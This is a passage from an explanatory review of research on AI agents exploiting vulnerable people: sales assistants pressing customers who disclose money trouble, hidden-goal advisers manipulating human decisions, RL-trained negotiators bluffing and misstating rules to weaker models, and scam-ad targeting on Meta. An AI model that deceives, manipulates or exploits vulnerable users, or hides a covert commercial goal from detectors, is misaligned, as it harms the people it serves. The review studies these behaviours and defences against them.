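Two of OpenAI's models showed no sign of targeting customers who disclosed distress or money trouble. GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the goal, pushing in at most 2.1% of replies under any prompt. GPT-5.4-mini pushed in 31.3% of replies under the overt goal, but the goal raised exploitation less for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't. Its targeting effect for money trouble was −6.7 points, and −12.0 with the promise of points. When told to sell a $120 seat selection, it advised a customer with little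 money not to pay for it on a 90-minute flight.

The older GPT-4.1-mini behaved much like the open models, so something changed between generations of OpenAI's models. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside a model are possible, though they can't tell from their tests which part of OpenAI's training made the difference. Newer models aren't automatically safer, since Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model they tested, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble.

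A safeguard in one model protects only the customers of companies that use that model. A company that compares assistants by how much they sell might replace GPT-6.1-sol with a model that pushes customers harder. If exploiting customers raises sales, the company would be selecting for exploitation without training anything or knowing why the model it chose sells more.

### What a goal in the prompt can show

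The experiment shows that an ordinary instruction to sell is enough to make many models use a customer's troubles against her. The overt prompt didn't mention vulnerability, so the assistants came up with that method themselves, though a person gave them the goal. Nobody trained the assistants on sales, so the results aren't evidence that training on outcomes produces targeting. The evidence for that comes from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned targeting from simulated approval.

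The results make it more plausible that training on sales could lead an assistant to exploit customers, because most of these models already try exploitative sales talk. If a company rewarded one of them for completed sales during training, and exploiting customers' money trouble closed more sales, the training would have plenty of examples to reinforce from the first round.

The comparison is between an anxious customer and a calm one, rather than one who reveals nothing, so some of the effect may come from the calm customer giving the assistant less to use in a sales pitch. The customers are also synthetic, and each conversation has only one reply. Every sales goal tested conflicts with the model's own advice, though many real sales goals don't.

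### Detecting exploitation from the conversation

A regulator or a browser extension usually has access only to what the customer sees. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to tell exploitative pushes from ordinary sales talk without access to the system prompt. They trained these detectors on replies that the open models gave under the overt goal, then tested them on new decisions, on all four prompts with a goal, and on closed models not used in training.

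Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, averaged at most 62% without training for the task.

Reading the customer's message helps a detector because the same reply can be exploitative with one customer and harmless with another. The researchers tested this by replacing the customer's disclosure with its opposite and having the two judge models label the message and reply again. In cases where the label changed, a detector that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time.

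The detectors missed exploitation most often when it targeted the people it would presumably hurt most. With closed models, they missed 30.4% of exploitative pushes aimed at customers who were short of money, but only 3.3% of those aimed at customers who said money was no issue. The researchers suggest this happens because kind replies also mention the customer's troubles, so comforting replies and pressuring ones share most of their words. They recommend a lower threshold for flagging replies to such customers, or human review.

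Exploitation is also rarer in practice than in a balanced test. In a more natural mix of replies from the open models, with and without the overt goal, 9.1% were exploitative pushes. One of the better detectors found about two-thirds of them, and about a third of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Detectors also did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training, and customers can disclose many besides the four in the study, such as grief or a language barrier.

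Proving that a company set the goal is even harder, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. The researchers scored a detector by the chance that it would rank a random push made under a goal above a random push made without one, so guessing would score 50%. The score was about 94% on overt goals, but on covert goals it fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones. Two human annotators did little better than guessing on a sample of covert pushes, getting 56% and 66% right. Training the detector on several kinds of prompt, including covert ones, raised its score for closed models to 84%.

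The detectors still detected exploitation when the goals were covert. An investigator might therefore be able to show that a customer got exploitative advice, but not that the company had asked for it. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register their commercial goals so investigators could look them up.

### Do customers give in?

Jiang and colleagues studied what assistants write and did not measure customers' behavior, but their incentive prompt follows an earlier experiment with real people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 participants discuss everyday decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three bad ones. Some participants got a neutral adviser, some got one with a hidden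 goal of promoting a bad option, and some got one with the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics. Under the hidden goal, the promoted option was worth 100 points, the other bad options 50 each and the good one 0.

The study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the published version, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the hidden goal multiplied the odds of preferring a bad option by roughly five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

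Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the harm, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of participants volunteered a suspicion about the adviser that had only a hidden goal, compared with 28.9% for the adviser that also had tactics.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* examines the same question on a much larger scale, with 10,101 participants and one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants read cards that argued for one side. Others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its replies when it had only the goal and in 30.3% when it also had the instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they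 changed participants' views on policy or got them to sign a petition. The version with instructions did work better on some measures in finance and health.

How often a model manipulates is thus a poor guide to how well it succeeds. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those in which it maligned other people or made participants doubt their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern among 360 people whom a chatbot asked to donate to charity. Pessimistic chatbots lowered people's mood and seemed less trustworthy, yet people tended to donate more when asked by one.

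A 10.4-point increase in exploitation need not raise sales by 10.4 points. An assistant that has been given instructions but not trained on sales may use tactics that sound persuasive but don't work. Training on completed sales would tend to remove those tactics and keep the effective ones, so a trained assistant might manipulate less often but do more harm.

Following a sales assistant's advice doesn't always leave people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive chatbot got many more of them to pick sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. When the researchers let people trade the book for a dollar, the share who kept it didn't drop significantly. But a chatbot did lead people to worse choices in an experiment with money at stake, covered in Evidence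 Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). The 3,700 participants chose between two index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome, and the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference, which suggests that revealing a company's goal may not be enough to protect its customers.

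There is little evidence on whether vulnerable people give in more often. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem made somewhat more harmful financial choices, with weaker evidence of the same pattern among unemployed participants. But for ethical reasons they had screened out people at risk of psychological distress, and the decisions were hypothetical. The large Gemini study leaves vulnerable groups to future work.

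Knowledge may protect people less than one would expect. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno et al., 2026), 225 physicians made decisions about cases in their own field with an AI's help. When the researchers secretly instructed the AI to steer them toward harmful choices, the rate of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and more experienced physicians were not clearly safer. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with that AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

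## Bargaining and game-playing agents that meet weak opponents

A customer who dislikes a sales assistant's advice can ignore it but cannot penalize the assistant for it. In repeated games and haggling, the other side can retaliate or walk away, so researchers can compare what an agent learns from opponents who resist with what it learns from those who don't.

The best response to an opponent is the strategy that earns the most against that opponent. An agent that trains against one fixed opponent tends toward the best response, whatever it happens to be. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use a version in which a player earns these points per round:

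| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Over ten rounds against someone who always cooperates, constant defection earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, constant cooperation still earns 30, but constant defection earns only 14 because tit-for-tat retaliates in every round after the first. (A player who knows which round is the last can get 32 by defecting only then.) The rules and rewards are the same in both cases, so whether constant defection earns more than constant cooperation depends on whether the opponent retaliates.

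### Exploiting weak poker players

In two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses, so there is no room for cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A poker player using an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even in the long run against anyone, but wins much less from bad players than it could.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, compared poker strategies tailored to a particular opponent with a near-equilibrium program. They typically watched the opponent play five million hands, estimated how often it folded, called or raised in each kind of situation, and computed a strategy to beat it. Against a very weak program called A60, the tailored strategy won 2,170 millibets (thousandths of the basic bet) a hand, while the near-equilibrium program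 won 93. A60 would have lost only 750 a hand by folding every time.

But the strategy tailored to A60 lost to all seven other programs the researchers tried, by 305 to 701 millibets a hand. Exploiting one opponent's mistakes means making mistakes that a different opponent can exploit, so misjudging an opponent can lead to large losses. That risk somewhat discourages exploitation, and much later work on poker has tried to reduce the risk.

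Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The program computes its strategy as if the opponent follows the predicted pattern with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. Setting p to 0 gives the equilibrium strategy, and setting it to 1 gives the full best response. At values in between, the program can remove much of its exposure by giving up a little of its winnings. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a case in which p = 0.5 kept 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exposure.

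One game-playing agent starts from the equilibrium strategy and counts its opponent's actions. It treats a habit as a weakness only when the statistical evidence is strong. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the most a perfect opponent could win against that strategy, and discards the strategy if the amount exceeds a set limit. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card version of poker, the agent won 6.2 times as much as an all-or-nothing method that waited for firm proof before exploiting anyone.

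In this literature, a "safe" method is one that is safe for the exploiter. The weak player is protected only if the weakness is hard to see. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before Li and Huang's agent had confirmed any weakness, and it confirmed more in longer matches. The earlier arithmetic on faint cues also implies that an exploiter needs more evidence when the signs are weak.

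The designers of those programs built exploitation into them. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) instead had a poker agent learn it through reinforcement learning. They rewarded the agent for its winnings against a mixture of opponents, including strong past versions of itself and hand-written weak players. The agent could read the record of earlier hands against its current opponent, and used it as the cue for exploitation.

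In Leduc poker, the trained agent won 1.10 big blinds (a standard unit of betting) per hand from the weak players it had trained against, and about as much from weak players it had never met. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player. When the researchers hid the record from the agent, its winnings against its training opponents fell to 0.54. A single policy had learned to take more from weak players while still playing soundly against strong ones, much like the chatbot in the worked example that flatters only gameable users.

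The biggest losers in Leduc were reckless players who raised constantly. Cautious players lost little, so being weak at poker does not mean being timid. Nearly all the test opponents also followed fixed scripts, whereas a person who keeps losing may change tactics or quit. Poker players have also agreed to let others profit from their mistakes, unlike tax claimants or lonely chatbot users.

### A partner that punishes greed

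Piche and colleagues tested the point about retaliation with language models, using a game they call Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately gets rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

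Two honest players do best by giving all the coins to whoever values them more, which earns each player about 50 points a round on average. Two greedy players who always ask for everything get five coins each and average 27.5 points. When researchers trained models in the ordinary way, with each maximizing its own reward against a copy of itself, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up greedy.

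The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, against a fixed partner, OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The small model sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it had scissors and its partner had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the published example, it worked through the arithmetic in its written reasoning but did not consider whether its partner might be lying.

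GPT-OSS-120B was running at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have exposed the trick. The small model also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, though the researchers could afford only one training run against it.

When the fixed partner was instead a model trained to punish greed, the learner could not get ahead and learned to cooperate. This partner was another Qwen-2.5-7B, but because it retaliated, it protected itself better than a model many times larger that did not. The comparison is good evidence for the mechanism because the partner's behavior changed while the learner's reward and training method stayed the same. But each learner met only one kind of partner, so unlike the poker example, the experiment doesn't show a single agent learning to tell the two kinds apart.

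#### How Advantage Alignment works

The researchers trained the retaliating partner with Advantage Alignment, a method that an earlier paper had developed for small neural networks. Ordinary RL adjusts each action according to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the average. An action with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. For player 1's action in round t, the total weight is

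A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k), summing over all earlier rounds k.

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two players' advantages, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ is slightly below 1, which makes recent rounds count more. The sum measures how well player 1 has been doing lately. Training reinforces actions that help player 2 when the sum is positive and actions that hurt player 2 when it is negative.

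Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and a generous move has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. Ordinary RL gives this move a weight of −1 and discourages it whatever happened before. If the previous round went well for player 1, with an advantage of 2, the added term is 0.9 × 2 × (0.9 × 2) = 3.24. The total is then 2.24, and training encourages generosity. If the previous round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the total is −4.24, and training discourages generosity much more strongly than ordinary RL would. Over many games, this teaches player 1 something close to tit-for-tat.

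The method requires access to the other player's advantages during training, but not afterward. It is also somewhat unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when the researchers set β to 0, every run did.

Even agents trained this way took advantage of partners who never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 44.9 points a round against unconditionally cooperative partners, who averaged 37.1. An agent can learn to respond to punishment and still exploit those who cannot punish it. Training with retaliating partners may still help, but this result suggests it would mainly protect people who can retaliate too.

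### A buyer trained to haggle

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to bargain over ordinary goods from Amazon. The buyer was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and a second copy of the same model played the seller. The buyer had a secret budget B, the seller had a secret cost C, and they had six rounds to agree on a price P. The buyer's reward was

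R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When the buyer's budget was above the seller's cost, a reward of 1 meant the buyer got the item at cost, and 0 meant it paid its whole budget. The buyer also earned 0 if the negotiation failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer did best by walking away. The reward took no account of honesty or what happened to the seller.

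Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, and the researchers divide what happened into four phases:

- **Greed (iterations 0 to 12).** The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. It quickly learned to open much lower, and its reward rose.
- **Deadlock (12 to 20).** Its opening offers became so low that sellers kept refusing, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal.
- **Concession (20 to 30).** It raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered.
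- **Persuasion (30 to 60).** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

One test product was a cologne listed at $70. It had cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer could spend up to $56. The untrained buyer offered $50, then told the seller its maximum and paid the full $56. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, which it said was its limit. The seller accepted, earning the buyer a reward of 0.79. Both the claim about $30 and the buyer's opening plea of being "really tight on budget" were bluffs. The buyer's instructions included a sample message with a similar plea and a $10 offer, so training may have reinforced a line the model had already been given.

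On 128 products held out from training, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, got 0.40, and the trained buyer's starting model got 0.01. GPT-5.4 closed as many deals as the trained buyer but at higher prices.

#### Which sellers lost the most?

The researchers also tested the trained buyer against three sellers, each instructed to adopt a different personality. The begging seller acted desperate and pleaded for a better price, the insulting seller threatened and abused the buyer, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer.

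| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Reported share of the surplus | Negotiations ending in a deal | Reward before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.77 | 0.84 | 92% | 0.01 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.70 | 77% | −0.02 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 73% | −0.16 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.13 | 40% | −0.37 |

The surplus is the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's budget. The begging seller lost more of it than the two hostile sellers, but this is weak evidence that the buyer had learned to prey on desperation, because the neutral seller, who showed no weakness, lost the most as measured by the buyer's reward. The ranking of sellers was the same for the model before training and for GPT-5.4. It therefore probably comes from how the sellers behave, since a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything will lose little to any buyer.

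Training raised the buyer's reward by 0.71 with the begging seller and 0.75 with the neutral one. If reward is used as a proxy for exploitation, training had almost no targeting effect (about −0.04). This is unsurprising, because the buyer trained only against neutral sellers and so could not have learned to use begging as a cue.

The table's surplus shares also seem to be calculated in two different ways. All four are supposed to cover only completed deals, and the neutral figure does. The other three are almost identical to the rewards, even though 23% to 60% of those negotiations failed, so they appear to include each failure as a zero. If so, dividing by the deal rate puts the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals at about 0.91 with begging sellers, 0.68 with insulting ones and 0.33 with unyielding ones. Begging sellers would then have walked away more often than neutral sellers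 but given up slightly more when they did sell. These estimates are rough, and the negotiations that failed may have differed from those that succeeded.

The begging seller is also a poor stand-in for a person in need, because its instructions were to use sadness as a bargaining tactic to get a higher price. Someone who has to sell a car today to pay the rent might accept almost any price. The experiment ruled out the worst version of that case, because the software stepped in whenever a seller tried to go below cost. Liu and colleagues added this floor so that the buyer would not learn to profit from the seller's mistakes. The precaution was sensible, but it meant the study could not test whether training would have taught the buyer to push people into ruinous sales.

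When the stronger GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41. That was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller, so the trained buyer had learned skills that also worked against a seller it had not trained with.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that language models able to work out a counterpart's weak points profit from them without further training. The agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, color and warranty. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal.

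| Who knew the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's drop from 0.446 to 0.402 is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of the gain a shrewd seller would have made. Negotiations also failed more often, at 22% compared with 13% when neither side was informed.

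The agents understood what they had read, and in their written reasoning they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But the sellers tended to use this knowledge to give the buyer the terms it wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was essentially the same as when the buyer gave way. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a matching demand before every offer didn't make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it led to more failures.

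These results suggest that capable models don't always exploit weakness as soon as they see it. In the car negotiations, the final price depended heavily on the first price anyone proposed and hardly at all on how much either side cared about price. The haggling buyer learned to use this effect, lowering its opening offer within the first dozen iterations. The two experiments used different models and products, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the view that training that rewards outcomes can teach a model to turn knowledge it already has into an advantage.

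### Losing without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied bargaining over real belongings rather than in simulation. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell for them, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and how to bargain. The agents then negotiated in Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting anyone. In the run whose trades the employees carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

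The company ran three more versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Comparing sales of the same item, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizable because the median price was $12. The same person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

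Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its chance of selling, the price it got or the price it paid, so a person with a weaker agent couldn't close the gap just by asking it to be tougher.

The experiment shows that being represented by a weaker model costs people money, but it doesn't show that Opus agents singled out the people with Haiku agents. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers an average of $24.18 and other Opus buyers $18.63, but those averages cover different items. The estimates that compare the same items treat the buyer's model and the seller's model as separate effects, so they can't show whether Opus bargained harder against Haiku. No one had trained the agents on the profits from this market, either.

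The people who lost out mostly did not seem to realize it. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They could see the results of all the runs when they made this comparison, which a customer in a real market could not.

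The survey was so small that it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. These employees may also have cared less about a difference of two or three dollars on secondhand goods than about getting something they liked. Still, people who don't notice that they got a bad deal are unlikely to resist the next one.

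## Advertising: scam ads, college ads and gambling offers

An advertising platform chooses whom to target each time it shows an ad, whereas a bargaining agent has to deal with whoever is on the other side. Advertising is therefore a natural place to look for drift in who gets targeted.

### How an ad auction finds people who respond

When someone scrolls through a feed, the platform runs an auction for the next ad space. Each advertiser has told the platform what result it wants, such as a click, a sign-up or a purchase, and what it will pay for one. The platform predicts how likely the person is to produce that result, based on what they and similar people have done before. It multiplies the bid by this probability to score each ad, and the ad with the highest score generally wins. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also adds points for the ad's quality. The platform uses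 what the person does next to make later predictions.

Suppose a fake investment scheme bids $50 per sign-up and a shoe shop bids $10 per sale. Every viewer has a 1% chance of buying the shoes, so the shoe ad always scores 10 cents. The scam ad's score depends on who sees it. The last column gives its score if the platform suspects fraud and counts only a third of the bid.

| Person | Chance of signing up for the scam | Scam ad's score | Score with the penalty |
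|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 5 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Ben | 0.4% | 20 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Cora | 2% | $1.00 | 33 cents |

Without the penalty, the scam ad loses the auction for Ana and wins the ones for Ben and Cora. The scammer named a result and a price, and the platform used its predictions to decide who saw the ad, so he didn't have to ask for older people, lonely people or people in debt.

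The same process helps the shoe shop find people who want shoes, which benefits both. But a high predicted response can mean either that someone wants a product or that they can't tell it is fake, and the auction treats the two alike. All three conditions for the mechanism can hold here, because people differ in how easily a scam fools them, their past behavior helps predict this, and the score leaves out the money they lose.

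### Scam ads on Meta's platforms

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalization system is meant to match ads to a user's interests. In the example, a click would raise Cora's 2% and make the next scam ad more likely to win.

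Meta also estimates the chance that an advertiser is a fraud, but bans the advertiser only if the estimate is 95% or higher. If the estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% are frauds, and all 100 can keep advertising. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders stayed on the platform after more than 500 strikes.

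Suspected fraudsters below the threshold have to pay more to win an auction. Reuters reports that Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024 to discourage such advertisers, and that it expected to sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall.

In the table, the penalty stops the scam ad from reaching Ben, who was only somewhat likely to sign up, but Cora still sees it. If winners pay just enough to beat the next ad, the scam advertiser now pays 30 cents to reach her instead of 10. A penalty like this can reduce the number of people who see scams while concentrating the remaining ads on those most likely to fall for them. This is an inference from a simplified auction, and Reuters gives no breakdown of who kept seeing the ads.

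Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view", and that the 10% estimate was rough and had counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

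#### What people decided and what the system learned

The auction explains why people who click on scam ads see more of them, but the large supply of such ads depended heavily on decisions by Meta's managers. One was the 95% threshold. Another, according to a February 2025 document, barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million over six months. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit.

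Meta's advertising business in China comes closer to an experiment. A second Reuters article, from December 2025, reports that ads for scams and other banned content made up about 19% of the company's revenue from Chinese advertisers in 2024. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Fraud seems to have fallen when enforcement tightened and risen when it loosened. Nothing in the article suggests that Meta had changed its system for choosing an ad's audience.

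Reporting fraud had little effect. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports concerned messages, not paid ads, but they show how a platform can make users' resistance less effective by ignoring it. Complaints may have no effect even though each click on an ad immediately influences the next auction.

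### Lawsuits and Meta's response

Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta in May 2026 under state laws on false advertising and unfair business practices (Insurance Journal, *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. It is seeking civil penalties, restitution for consumers and an order requiring Meta to deal with scam ads (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). Meta calls the suit unfounded and says that in the past year it has removed more than 159 million scam ads, expanded its checks on advertisers' identities and added warnings about suspicious friend requests.

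Santa Clara alleges that Meta's AI tools actively target vulnerable consumers, according to *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta's Role* (2026), an account of the complaint by the law firm BLB&G. Rhode Island alleges that Meta knowingly used data about its users to help advertisers reach the vulnerable people most likely to engage with scams. To support this, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, says Reuters reported that Meta knows which consumers are most vulnerable to fraud. The November article makes a weaker claim, that the system shows more scam ads to people who click on them. A system can do this without anyone at Meta knowing who is vulnerable.

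Private suits have had mixed results. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge in California let investors proceed with a proposed class action over a penny-stock scheme. Meta had invoked Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what others post, but the investors alleged that the scammers had made the ads with Meta's generative AI tools. The Next Web (2026), apparently describing the same ruling, reports instead that the judge dismissed the case because the investors had not adequately alleged that Meta co-created the ads. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a California judge later dismissed a proposed class action over AI-enabled investment scams because federal securities law barred the state claims.

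Meta also argues that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). No court has yet decided whether Meta's delivery system targets people who are easy to defraud.

### Are the people reached vulnerable or just responsive?

Some people click on scam ads because they believe the offer, others because they are curious or bored, and a few because they want to see how the trick works. Most of these people will never send money, so a click is weak evidence of low resistance. A purchase or deposit is much stronger evidence. If a scammer sets the ad platform to look for people who pay, and reports each payment back to it, the platform learns from successful frauds instead of clicks made out of curiosity.

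The evidence on whether older people are more vulnerable to scam ads is mixed. Rhode Island's attorney general points to senior citizens who have lost substantial sums to fraudulent ads on Meta's platforms. The Federal Trade Commission has for years found that younger adults who report a fraud are more likely to have lost money, while older adults who lose money typically lose more. Those figures cover every kind of fraud and only the people who report it. They suggest that which age group is more vulnerable could depend on whether one counts victims or dollars lost.

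An ad's content can also affect who falls for it. FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* gives examples from one of the complaints, including a promise of "$1,400 checks" based on birth year and an offer of free government iPhones. People who need the money are probably more likely to respond to these ads, and the auction would then show them to more people like that. Other scams attract people with savings. In March 2025, US prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of a stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram ads to draw investors into WhatsApp groups with fake advisers. These investors lacked a way to tell that the advisers were impostors.

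A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, Reuters reports, but Meta's platforms have so many users that they could account for large losses without any targeting. Meta could test whether personalization adds to these losses by randomly choosing half of the people who click on a scam ad, keeping those clicks from influencing the ads they see later, and comparing how much money each half goes on to lose. If the losses were the same, personalization would be directing scam ads to people who are more likely to click but no more likely to lose money.

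### Why some scammers prefer an implausible message

Scammers looked for responsive people long before ad auctions did it for them. In Herley's model, a scammer benefits from sending an absurd email that only the most gullible answer, because each reply starts a correspondence that takes up his time. Most people who reply will eventually realize what is happening and stop. The scammer therefore wants few replies from people who won't pay, even if he loses some who would.

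Suppose a scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would each pay him $2,000 if he approached them the right way. Each reply takes $20 worth of his time. He can send a plausible message or an absurd one about a prince's lost fortune.

| | Plausible message | Absurd message |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 300 |
| Replies from people who will pay | 90 | 50 |
| Money collected | $180,000 | $100,000 |
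| Cost of answering replies | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Profit | −$20,000 | $94,000 |

The absurd message loses the scammer 40 victims but makes the scheme profitable. At these prices, the scammer breaks even when 1% of the people who reply will pay. Only 0.9% of those who reply to the plausible message will pay, compared with about 17% for the absurd one, because nearly everyone who wouldn't pay deletes the absurd message.

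The absurd message earns more only if each reply costs the scammer more than about $8.25. At 10 cents a reply, which might be realistic if a language model writes the answers, the plausible message earns $179,000 and the absurd one just under $100,000. When replies are that cheap, scammers no longer have a reason to drive skeptics away, so AI may make scams more believable and expose more people to them. Herley's argument is based on economics rather than scammers' accounts, and some scammers may write absurd emails simply because they copy old ones.

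A scammer who buys ads can leave part of the targeting to the platform, which predicts who will respond before showing them anything. The offer itself can also screen out skeptical people. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's rules by buying ads that asked people whether they wanted a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. More than 20,000 users saw the ads, and dozens inquired. Those inquiries would have given a real fraudster a short list of people who were not put off by an impossible return.

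### College ads and race

Buying ads also lets outside researchers make a controlled comparison without a platform's help. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann did this in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), a study of how Meta delivers college ads to Black and white users. For-profit colleges in the United States have long enrolled a disproportionate share of Black students, and several have faced legal action for misleading recruits about costs or job prospects.

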